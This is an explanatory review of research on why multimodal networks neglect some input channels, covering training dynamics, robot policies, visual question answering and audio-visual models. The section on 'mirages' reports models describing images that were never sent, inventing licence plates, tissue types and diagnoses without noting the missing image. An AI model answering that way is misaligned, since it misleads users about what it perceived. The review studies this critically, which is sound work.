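A network that receives both pictures and sound sometimes does worse than one that receives only pictures, even though it could match the simpler network by giving the sound a weight of zero. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in Kinetics, a set of about 260,000 video clips. The channels were the picture, the sound and the optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Every network trained on a combination of channels was less accurate than the network trained on only the best channel in that combination.

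| Channels | Joint network | Best single channel |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (picture) |
| Picture and flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (picture) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (picture) |

A better joint network existed in each case, but training didn't find it. Training starts from random weights and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The gradient shows which small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest. Gradient descent makes that change and repeats the process many thousands of times. No step checks whether the network uses all its inputs.

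Joint networks sometimes outperform single-channel ones, as with the hand-gesture network described earlier, which gained about two points from its second channel. Performing worse than a single-channel network is also different from neglecting a channel. A joint network can do worse because it relies too much on a poor channel, while one that ignores a channel completely can match the best single-channel network exactly.

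### Channels that overfit at different speeds

A network overfits when it learns patterns that hold in its training examples but not in new ones. The joint networks showed the usual signs of overfitting. They were more accurate than the single-channel networks on the training clips in almost every case, but less accurate on new clips.

Size does not seem to fully explain why training leaves a channel unused. A network for pictures and sound has nearly twice as many weights as one for pictures alone, but a version that fused the channels earlier, with 37% fewer weights, beat the picture-only network by just 0.2 points. A version with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, beat it by 0.3 points.

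Wang and colleagues also blame a difference between the channels. Of the networks they trained on one channel, the sound network overfitted most and the picture network least. They measure this with the overfitting-to-generalization ratio:

OGR = increase in the gap between validation loss and training loss / decrease in validation loss

Validation loss is the loss on examples held back from training. Suppose that over ten passes through the data, the picture network's training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.4 and its validation loss from 2.1 to 1.6. The gap between the two losses grows by 0.1 while the validation loss falls by 0.5, so the ratio of gap growth to validation improvement is 0.2. If the sound network's training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2 and its validation loss only from 2.2 to 2.0, its ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3. Most of what the sound network learned in that time does not help on new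 clips.

Joint training puts both channels on one schedule, but the sound channel is already memorising training clips while the picture channel is still learning, so no stopping point suits both. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the channels' losses to allow for this, accuracy with picture and sound rose to 75.8%, so the sound did contain useful information.

This explains the lost accuracy well, but it explains neglect only indirectly. In the Kinetics networks, the sound had too much influence. Neglect can follow when engineers stop training early to limit the loss of accuracy, and Wang and colleagues found that early stopping tended to leave the picture channel undertrained.

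### Two views of the same breast

Training can treat two channels unequally even when both carry the same kind of signal. In breast screening, radiologists examine two X-ray images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. In *Improving the Ability of Deep Neural Networks to Use Information*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) studied how networks learn from the two views. The layers for one view had larger gradients and contributed more to reducing the loss.

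Wu and colleagues' slides also compare two networks from an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019). The "joint" network makes its predictions from the combined features of all four images, two per breast. The "image-wise" network makes a separate prediction from each image and averages them. The joint network had an AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, of 0.822, and the image-wise network had 0.830. With heatmaps as an extra input, the AUCs were 0.860 and 0.875, respectively.

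These differences are small, and averaging several separate predictions tends to cancel out errors, so the image-wise network may have done better for that reason alone. Larger gradients for one view are direct evidence of unequal learning, but they don't establish that the finished network ignores the other view. Testing that would require swapping one view and checking whether the prediction changes. Still, the imbalance probably did some harm, since performance improved when the researchers used the same weights for both views or randomly withheld one during training.

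### The fastest channel takes over

Four of the six mammogram researchers later proposed the greedy-learning hypothesis, which says that a network comes to rely on whichever channel it learns from fastest. This could happen because, for the usual classification loss, the gradient is proportional to the error in the predicted probabilities. If a network starts by giving the correct label a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.5. Once the faster channel has raised that probability to 0.99, the error is 0.01, and the signal that trains the slower channel's encoder is 50 times weaker. The slower channel may still hold information that would help on new examples, but the network has almost no error left on the training examples to learn it from.

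Wu and colleagues trained dozens of networks on each of three tasks, varying the learning rate and the random starting weights. They measured imbalance as the difference between the two channels' conditional utilization rates, which can range from −1 to 1. As a control, they also trained networks on two copies of the same channel. In those networks, the imbalance averaged about zero, and either copy was equally likely to be favoured. With two different channels, it averaged about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for coloured digits and 0.1 for the front and rear views of three-dimensional objects. The networks consistently favoured one object view, even though networks trained on a single view reached 89% accuracy with one and 88% with the other.

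The coloured digits are the clearest case of harm. Each example pairs a grey image of a handwritten digit with a coloured one. Colour predicts the digit almost perfectly in the training data but much less well in the test data. A network that received only the grey images reached 99.1% accuracy, while the ordinary joint network reached 45.3%, not much better than the 41% for coloured images alone. The encoder could have learned to read the digit from the grey images, but colour was easier to learn during training.

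Penalizing large weights also increased the imbalance. On the object task, Wu and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights towards zero. The stronger the penalty, the more the networks relied on one view. This makes sense if two working pathways incur a larger penalty than one and the second barely improves performance on the training data.

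The evidence that speed causes the imbalance is weaker. Wu and colleagues measure speed by the size of the updates to the weights that bring in one channel, relative to those for the other channel. This measure varied across networks much as the imbalance did. That is not very surprising, because weights that receive larger updates are likely to end up with more influence. A stronger test would measure how fast a network learns from each channel alone, then use that to predict which channel a network trained on both will favour.

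Their intervention gave mixed results too. Boosting whichever channel lagged reduced the average imbalance from about 0.4 to 0.3 for gestures and from about 0.1 to zero for objects. Boosting a randomly chosen channel, without measuring any speeds, reduced the gesture imbalance more, to about 0.1.

### A contest that depends partly on luck

Huang and colleagues proved that a similar imbalance arises in one simple kind of network. Their data have two channels and K possible labels, and each label has its own feature in each channel, such as a shape in the picture and a word in the text. The feature is usually clear, but in a small fraction μ of a channel's examples, it is so much fainter than other features that the channel alone can't identify the label.

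Each channel has a one-layer encoder. The network adds the two encoders' scores for each label, and gradient descent trains it from small random weights. If the network has only one channel, it learns to classify every training example correctly but misclassifies about a fraction μ of new ones, mostly those with a faint feature. If it has both channels, it also classifies every training example correctly, but for each label it learns the feature from only one channel.

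Training can leave a channel unused because features that start stronger also grow faster. Near zero, an encoder's response rises as the third or a higher power of its input, so the better the encoder detects a feature, the faster that detection improves. Suppose two features start with strengths of 0.012 and 0.010, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its strength. The first reaches 1 after about 82 time units, when the second has reached only 0.057. If each had grown in proportion to its strength, the first would still have led by only 20%. Once the stronger feature has fitted the training examples, the gradient nearly vanishes, and the weaker one stays close to its starting strength.

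The winner depends on how strong the features are in the data and on how well each encoder's random starting weights happen to match them. Even a channel with much weaker features has some chance of winning. If channel 1 wins for a fraction p₁ of the labels and channel 2 for a fraction p₂, the joint network's error rate on new examples is approximately

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

Suppose the feature is faint in 1% of examples in the first channel and 4% in the second, and that the joint network learns to use the first channel for 70% of labels and the second for the rest. Its error rate is then about 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4%, or 1.9%, compared with 1% for the first channel alone. A network that used both channels well would fail only when both features were faint, which happens in 0.04% of examples if the two are independent. In this setting, the joint network's error rate is roughly a weighted average of the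 two channels' error rates, so it can't be meaningfully lower than that of the best single channel.

One part of the theorem is weaker than Huang and colleagues describe. It guarantees that a losing encoder, tested by itself, has an error rate of at least 1/K, which they call almost random guessing. Random guessing among K labels has an error rate of 1 − 1/K, so with 100 labels the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1%, while guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. The result for the joint network doesn't depend on this description.

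In the proof, the channels compete separately for each label, so a network could use text for some labels and images for others. An average over all labels might then look balanced even though the network neglects one channel or the other on every label. Huang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a network to classify items from images and text. For labels such as "fabric" and "business", an image-only network classified some items correctly, but the image encoder from joint training had zero accuracy.

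### A network small enough to solve by hand

Zhang and colleagues removed the nonlinear parts of the network, which let them calculate how long the slower channel has to wait. The simplest version takes one number from each channel, multiplies it by two weights in a row, and adds the results:

output = a₂a₁xA + b₂b₁xB

Suppose both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the correct output is y = xA + 0.2xB. All four weights start at the same tiny positive value. With squared error as the loss and very small steps, gradient descent changes channel A's weights at these rates:

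rate of change of a₁ = a₂ × eA

rate of change of a₂ = a₁ × eA

Here eA is the average of (y − output) × xA, which measures how closely the remaining error is related to channel A. The two weights start equal and stay equal, so each grows at a rate of eA times its own size. Channel B follows the same rule with eB.

At the start the output is almost zero, so the growth rates depend only on how each input varies with y:

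eA = 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.12

eB = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8

Exponential growth turns this modest difference into a large one. Channel A soon reaches a combined weight of 1.12, the best value if the network uses A alone. That is more than the correct weight of 1, because A gets credit for the part of B that it predicts. Channel B's growth rate then drops to

eB = 0.8 − 1.12 × 0.6 = 0.128

This equals 0.2 × (1 − 0.36), B's correct weight times the share of its variance that A can't predict. After learning A, the network learns B at less than a sixth of the original rate.

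Zhang and colleagues call this period the unimodal phase. In the example, the network already explains 98% of the variance in y during this phase, and the loss stays almost flat for a long time. An engineer could easily think training had finished. If training stopped there, changing channel B would barely affect the output, even though only B holds the information that could remove the remaining error.

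They define a channel's learning time as the time its combined weight takes to reach half the value at which it levels off. For very small starting weights, the ratio of the two learning times is

tB / tA = 1 + (1.12 − 0.8) / 0.128 = 3.5

The network approaches this limit slowly. If every weight starts at 0.001, a more exact calculation gives about 6 time units for A and 15 for B, a ratio of about 2.4.

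### What makes the delay longer or permanent

The model takes longer to learn to use the second channel when the two channels are more strongly correlated, because the first then accounts for more of what the second could have contributed. A larger gap between their initial growth rates also lengthens the delay.

Late fusion makes the wait longer. In the example, B's two weights are both tiny, and how fast each grows depends on the size of the other. With early fusion, the channels share the second weight, which is already large by the time the network has learned A, so B's own weight can change quickly. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear five-layer networks that classified a digit from two images, one of which was sometimes noisy. In fully connected networks, the ratio of the learning times was 1.3 when the channels met at the first layer and 6.4 when they met at the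 fifth. In convolutional networks, a type designed for images, it rose from 1.0 to 2.5.

Smaller starting weights lengthen the delay in absolute terms, because the second channel has further to grow. With intermediate fusion, however, larger starting weights lengthen it relative to the time taken to learn the first channel.

The channel that a network learns first may not be the more useful one. Suppose two channels, A and B, are uncorrelated. A has a standard deviation of 3 and a correct weight of 1, while B has a standard deviation of 1 and a correct weight of 4. Their initial growth rates are 9 and 4, so the network learns A first, even though B accounts for 16/25 of the variance in the output. Recording a channel in different units changes its growth rate and can change which channel the network learns first.

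In this linear network, the delay always ends if training continues and the channels aren't perfectly correlated, but stopping early to limit overfitting can make it permanent. Zhang and colleagues trained late-fusion networks with 50 numbers per channel. With 700 training examples, the networks eventually learned both channels and did better on new data than a single-channel network could. With only 70, they overfitted the first channel before learning the second. Stopping training when performance on new data was best left the second channel unlearned, while continuing until both were learned left the first overfitted. Wang and colleagues found the same dilemma in the video networks, but in the linear network its cause can be calculated.

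### What the small network leaves out

Like the additive models described earlier, the toy network can't represent a task in which an instruction changes which part of the picture matters, so it can model how a robot might learn to ignore its instructions but not how it could learn to follow them. The network's inputs are also fixed, whereas a real encoder has to learn useful features, and some take much longer to learn than others.

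Early fusion does not always solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave nonlinear networks a task in which one channel made a simple linear contribution and the other contained an exclusive-or of two numbers. Late-fusion networks always learned the task, but early-fusion networks sometimes got stuck using only the linear channel when that channel varied a lot. Having separate encoders helped the late-fusion networks learn the harder feature.

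The toy model's most important omission for current systems is pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general data set before training on the task. The toy model starts both channels from the same tiny weights, but a robot policy built from a VLM has learned a good deal about words and images before its first demonstration.

### When one channel starts ahead

In the toy network, larger starting weights can cause channel B to be learned before channel A, even though B's weights grow more slowly. If A's weights start at 0.001, B's need to start only about seven times larger. In this example, the network would still learn A afterwards, because A holds a lot of information that B lacks. If each channel fully determined the answer, learning one would leave no error for the other to correct.

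Xie and Alanwar tested a robot policy in a situation close to this one. They used LIBERO-Goal, the part of LIBERO in which ten goals share one scene and only the instruction identifies the task. They wanted to know whether the policy would stop following instructions if the image also identified the task.

They trained OpenVLA, a pretrained VLA with seven billion parameters, twice on the same 428 demonstrations. For one run, they painted a coloured square in the top-left corner of every image from the main camera, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square was 32 pixels wide in an image 256 pixels wide, so it covered about 1.6% of it. The control run had no square. Both runs lasted 15,005 steps and used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

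The policy trained with tags learned essentially nothing from them, even though the tag, a square, named the task in every training frame. In the main test, the tag named one task and the instruction named another. The tagged policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control, which was given no tag. When Xie and Alanwar scrambled the instruction's letters or deleted it, the tagged policy completed the task named by the tag in 7% to 8% of episodes, and the control completed that task in 3% to 6%. Removing the tag, or changing it to match the instruction, changed no result by more than five percentage points, which is about the margin of error.

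This is evidence against the view that predictability alone determines which channel a policy uses. On that view, a policy ignores its instruction when the camera image already reveals the task. The tag removed all remaining uncertainty about the task, so the instruction added no information, yet the policy kept following it. The tag also added no information beyond the instruction, so the amount of information could not determine which one the policy would learn to use. Xie and Alanwar attribute the result to the instruction pathway's head start from pretraining, which meant it already fitted the data.

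That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that the tag was too hard to learn with so few trainable weights in so few steps. A third run with the tag but no instruction would have tested this. If the policy in that run had learned the ten colours, the head start would be a much stronger explanation for why the tag went unused. Each condition also had only one training run, so the result could be partly due to chance.

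A channel's head start also needs its own measurement. When policies of the same design ignore instructions and rely on the arrangement of objects, Xie and Alanwar say the arrangement had a head start because the vision encoder already represents it. But if the winning channel is always said to have had a head start, the explanation fits every outcome and can't predict which channel will win. Measuring how quickly the pretrained model learns the task from each channel alone, before joint training, would make the explanation testable.

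### From small networks to large models

Xie and Alanwar describe the result as the modality competition that Huang and colleagues analysed. The two are similar, but Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case. It applies to late-fusion networks with one-layer encoders, trained from small random weights on artificial data with a very large number of labels. A pretrained policy doesn't start from small random weights, and its image and instruction tokens interact through many shared layers.

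The unimodal phase has a similar status. Zhang and colleagues derived its length for linear networks with small starting weights and confirmed the general pattern in small nonlinear ones. Their result on fusion depth gives some reason to expect shorter delays in VLMs, where both channels pass through the same language model. But the language model is trained on text long before it receives an image, and the formulas don't cover the effect of such a large head start. The greedy-learning hypothesis and the overfitting account rest on experiments with classifiers, mostly small ones by current standards. Wang and colleagues prove a formula for weighting the channels' gradients, but they don't prove that different rates of overfitting cause the loss in accuracy.

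Newer theory adds another possible cause but doesn't close this gap. Huang, Wu and Yang (2026) argue in *Confidence Falls Short* that a weak channel can remain uncertain even if it trains alone. In their theorem, a weak channel is one that often leaves the correct label ambiguous, and further training stops making the network more certain as it approaches the best possible predictions from that channel. In two audio-visual data sets, updates that improved the sound network's predictions also tended to make them more confident, but for video there was almost no such link. This held whether the channels trained separately or together.

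If a system averages its channels' predictions, the less confident channel has less influence on the result. Suppose sound gives "happy" a probability of 0.95 and video gives it 0.4. The average is 0.675, so the system answers "happy" even though video alone puts the probability below 0.5. This may be the right outcome, because a channel that leaves the answer ambiguous should produce uncertain predictions. The theorem describes a network approaching the correct level of uncertainty, so it could explain justified down-weighting as easily as neglect.

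Later papers often treat the older accounts as settled. *MOSAIC* (Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites greedy learning and modality competition as reasons why joint networks fall short, then proposes a transformer that gives each channel its own weights. On four tasks about Japanese conversations, its average score was 7.4 points higher than an ordinary fusion model's. That supports the design, but separate weights could help for other reasons, such as reducing interference between the four tasks. For large pretrained models, both explanations remain hypotheses, and the coloured tag suggests that any account of such models will have to include what they learned before the channels were combined.

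## Answers about pictures and sounds that the model did not use

Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a photograph, provided an early example of a channel that training leaves unused. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal et al., 2017) reported that in a popular data set, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Many systems did well by guessing from the question. Goyal and colleagues rebuilt the data set to pair questions with two similar photographs that had different answers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal et al., 2018) showed that the accuracy of existing systems fell sharply when the data was rearranged so that the usual answers in training were no longer the usual ones in testing. Later benchmarks were designed to exclude guessable questions from the start. MMMU-Pro,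 for instance, leaves out questions that text-only models could answer.

### Describing images that nobody sent

Models can answer many questions about images without seeing them. Asadi and colleagues, who devised the mirage score, wrote 200 questions across 20 categories and gave them to models without the images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They used GPT-5 to judge the responses, and counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt.

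The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. The test included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas license plate as BYR 3342 and the number of people in a crowd as 98. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depends a good deal on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The consumer chat apps reported the missing image more often than the same models did through the API, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. All these models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for later ones.

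In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including skin moles, heart traces and brain scans. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered both. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

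This would be a serious fault in an app where a patient's photograph fails to upload. It is less clear whether it amounts to a bias toward disease. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, and it asked for a diagnosis. People who request a diagnosis from a pathology slide are more likely to be ill than people in general, so always guessing "normal" would also be wrong. Measuring a bias would require knowing how often people who send such requests have each disease.

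### How much of a benchmark score survives

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark and was highest on the medical ones.

These percentages include lucky guesses, which matter most on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, where the questions they used have yes-or-no answers.

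For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the study reports enough counts to work out both accuracies.

| Model | Benchmark | Without images | With images | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 points |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 points |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MicroVQA | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 points |
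| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedXpertQA | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 points |

Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model and benchmark they tested, but by their own counts this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA. Images also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy about twice as much as its predecessor's, partly because the newer model scored lower without them. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but this comparison doesn't support the idea that newer models rely less on images.

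### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On a held-out test, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations much like those of models that were given the X-rays. Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its earlier training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

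This result is strong evidence against the benchmark. The wording of the questions and options contains patterns that give away the answers, and 100,000 examples were enough for a small model to learn them. The result is much weaker evidence about the frontier models or the radiologists, because neither group had trained on those examples. It doesn't show that the small model could read an X-ray better than a doctor.

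Patterns like these may also explain why GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Without images, it scored higher in 23 of 30 MMMU-Pro subjects when the prompt did not mention the missing image, and lower in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model draws on hidden regularities in the benchmark when it behaves as if an image were present, but reasons more cautiously from the question when told to guess. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits the idea that models have learned patterns specific to particular benchmarks.

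The evidence for two separate modes is thin, though. The comparison covers one model, and the guessing prompt both told the model to guess and asked it to write down the reason for its choice. Either instruction could affect accuracy without any switch between modes. Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as an inference that needs further tests.

### A missing image is not an ignored one

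The study found that many benchmark questions are guessable and that models often fail to report a missing image. None of these results shows that a model ignores an image it has received. A model that makes full use of every image it receives could still fail to report a missing one and score well on guessable questions.

This objection is stronger because the prompts for most of the benchmarks required the model to select exactly one answer. A student who has to answer an exam question with a missing diagram will also guess, and that guess wouldn't show that the student ignores diagrams. The objection is weaker for the 200 open-ended questions, where the models could have said that they had no image.

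There is also good evidence that the images mattered. On the MMMU-Pro questions that B-Clean left in, GPT-5.1 still scored 67% with images and Gemini 3 Pro scored 73%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. On the MicroVQA questions that B-Clean left in, the three models scored between 15% and 23%, about what guessing among five options would give. So the images determined many answers about college subjects but seem to have helped very little with the remaining microscopy questions, though the models may have processed the slides and misread them.

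Asadi and colleagues reply that a model grounded in its images should ask for an image when one is missing, and that a vision test is not meant to measure how accurately a model can answer from text alone. Both points are fair, but they concern reliability and benchmarks, and do not establish what models do with an image they are given.

### The same answer with and without the picture

Ben-Levi and colleagues studied that question with two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image. If the model said it couldn't tell without the image, they took this as a sign that its answer with the image depended on the image. They left out the cases in between.

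A probe trained on such labels might learn only which topics or question styles go with each label. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword every question four times. Sometimes a slight rewording changed the label, which gave them pairs with the same picture and almost the same question but different labels.

They then trained linear probes on the network's internal states, recorded while the image was present, to distinguish the two kinds of answer. Probes on the main stream of internal states were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the model's answers was right 58% to 67% of the time for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. The internal states therefore add some information beyond the wording, but the advantage ranges from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

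The main new idea is that the same behaviour may have two causes. In the first, which Ben-Levi and colleagues call textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question and doesn't use visual information. In the second, the spurious image, the question doesn't give away the answer but leads the model to represent visual details that aren't in the picture, and the model answers from those. The distinction would matter in practice because rewriting questions could remove textual bias but would probably leave spurious images.

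Ben-Levi and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini which questions a person could answer only by looking at the image. On VQA-RAD, 98% of the questions with mirage-like answers were of this kind, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. They infer that spurious images explain most of the VQA-RAD cases. But 99% of the VQA-RAD questions whose answers were not mirage-like also needed the image, so the 98% figure doesn't help explain why only some answers were mirage-like. On the other two benchmarks, separating the questions that need an image from those that don't did not make the probes more accurate. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis, and this evidence doesn't support much more than that.

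The labels have a more basic problem. If a model guesses "clear lungs" without an X-ray and then correctly reads clear lungs from the real one, the study labels its answer mirage-like. The swapped chest X-rays described earlier avoid this problem, so they are better evidence of neglect.

### Looking and still getting it wrong

A model can also fail because it sees poorly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with images and some with text only. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

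The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The exam groups its questions into families of four close variants. When a model had to be right consistently across a family and over repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%. Much of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once. A model with a 97% chance of getting each of four questions right, and with independent errors, gets all four right 89% of the time.

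Models that generally ignored pictures could not score this high, because general knowledge is not enough to work out how many mugs in a particular photograph are steaming. Yet errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is what one would expect if the vision encoder had failed to capture a detail, because reasoning cannot recover it afterwards.

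If longer reasoning doesn't fix these errors, that doesn't prove poor perception, because longer reasoning might not fix neglect either. A model that expects hot coffee to steam could perceive a cold mug and still count it as steaming, much as the models that saw a blue banana answered "yellow". The exam checks whether answers are right but doesn't compare answers across different versions of a picture, so it can't distinguish neglect from poor perception. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the 73% describes their collection, not everyday use. Within those limits, the exam suggests that the best current models usually use their images, and that researchers should check for poor perception before blaming neglect.

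### Hearing a helicopter that made no sound

The evidence for neglect is stronger for sound than for pictures. Audio-visual language models accept text and video with sound. In ordinary video, the sounds usually match the picture, so a model can often name them correctly from the picture alone. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, separated the two channels by swapping sound tracks.

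The researchers started from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube clips with written descriptions of their sounds. For 250 clips, they replaced the sound with a track whose description had as little as possible in common with the picture. Another 250 clips kept their own sound. The model had to describe both the picture and the sound. A second language model compared its answers with the reference descriptions and scored the picture and sound descriptions separately from 0 to 1. On a sample of 200, the second model's scores for sound had a rank correlation of 0.816 with those of two human raters.

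Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the main model in the study, scored 60% for sound on the original clips and 23% on the swapped ones. In one example, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child talking. When asked what it heard, the model described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct". It did later mention the child, along with some music.

To find out whether the network had detected the sounds at all, Selvakumar and colleagues used the logit lens. A language model's last step turns an internal state into scores for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to states from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the word each state is closest to. The states for the sound tokens often gave suitable words, such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some in Chinese. The researchers then checked how many of the real sounds appeared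 among these words. The table compares this with the score for the written descriptions of the swapped clips.

| Model | Real sounds found in internal states | Score of the written description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the left column counts only whether the right sounds appear somewhere, while the description scores are also lowered for invented sounds. Still, the networks clearly held information about sounds that they left out of their descriptions, so sound was readable even in the strict sense.

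### Blocking the picture brings the sound back

As Qwen2.5-Omni wrote, 40% to 50% of the attention from its new words went to the sound tokens in the first few layers and almost none after that, while attention to the video grew in the middle and later layers. Attention is weak evidence of use, so Selvakumar and colleagues also blocked the route from the video tokens to the new words, nine layers at a time, and asked the model to describe the sound.

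For clips with swapped sound, blocking the video in the last layers improved the descriptions of sound by about half, making them almost as good as those for the original clips. VideoLLaMA 2.1 also improved greatly, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less. In these clips, the video was interfering with an answer the model could otherwise give.

The sound did have some influence on the models' answers. When the researchers blocked the sound tokens instead, the descriptions of the swapped sound lost up to half of their accuracy. "Dominance" therefore describes the result better than "complete neglect". The dominance is still hard to justify, because the models were asked to describe what they heard, and the picture held no information about that.

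When the videos had their original sound, blocking the sound tokens reduced the accuracy of the model's sound descriptions by only about 10%. The model could evidently infer most of the sounds from the picture. Some sound information may also have got through in the layers that the researchers did not block. In either case, an engineer who tested the model only on ordinary video could easily believe that it was using the sound.

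### Did the picture bias come from the base model?

Developers build many audio-visual models by adding a sound encoder to a VLM and training it further. Selvakumar and colleagues suspected that the preference for pictures comes from the original VLM. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-Omni describe the sounds in each clip. At every word, they gave Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as its base model, the picture and the text so far, but no sound. They then checked how highly Qwen2.5-VL ranked the word that Qwen2.5-Omni had chosen.

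For words about sounds, the model's choice matched the base model's first choice 66% of the time and was among its top three 85% of the time. InternOmni, which is built directly on the VLM InternVL, gave similar results, with 71% of words matching InternVL's first choice. In the helicopter clip, the base model would also have chosen the words about the helicopter but not the words about the child speaking, which suggests that these words came from the sound.

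These figures overstate the similarity for two reasons. First, the base model is given the earlier part of the answer, and after "the sound of a helicopter flying over a", almost any language model will choose a word like "city". Second, half of the clips had their original sound. If a dog is barking on screen, a model that uses the audio and a model that infers the sound from the picture will both write "barking". Reporting the swapped clips separately would have been more informative.

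The comparison shows that the answers resemble those of a model without sound, but it doesn't show why. One possible cause is that the model started from a VLM, which gave pictures a head start. That would fit the case of the robot policy, which kept following its instruction because language had a head start. Another is that the later training used mostly visual examples. Selvakumar and colleagues say only that the bias could come from either. To tell these causes apart, someone would have to train two models on the same audio-visual data, one starting from a VLM and one from a language model that had never processed images.

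*Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) adds a third possible explanation, that vision encoders usually learn from much more data than sound encoders. It gives more evidence that pictures dominate, using AVHBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that depend on one channel while the other may suggest the wrong answer. Giving a model more video frames lowered its accuracy on questions about sound from 76.8% to 74.0%, whereas adding sound raised its accuracy on questions about the picture from 61.5% to 77.2%.

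A drop of 2.8 points is small, but the gain of almost 16 points means that the sound had a large effect on answers about the picture. Selvakumar and colleagues found that removing the video from the same benchmark lowered accuracy on the sound questions slightly, from 75.6% to 73.0%, and concluded that the benchmark's pictures aren't misleading enough to test for visual dominance. The swapped clips are a harder test and provide most of the evidence.

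### Speech that belongs to another video

Models don't always favor pictures over sound. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,405 questions about cooking videos with speech. In the simplest task, the model had to decide whether the speech described what was happening on screen. Half of the videos had speech from a different video, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

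Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 78%. The newer Qwen3-Omni was right only 55% of the time because it accepted about nine in ten of the mismatched pairs as well as every matching one. VideoLLaMA 2 answered "yes" for every pair.

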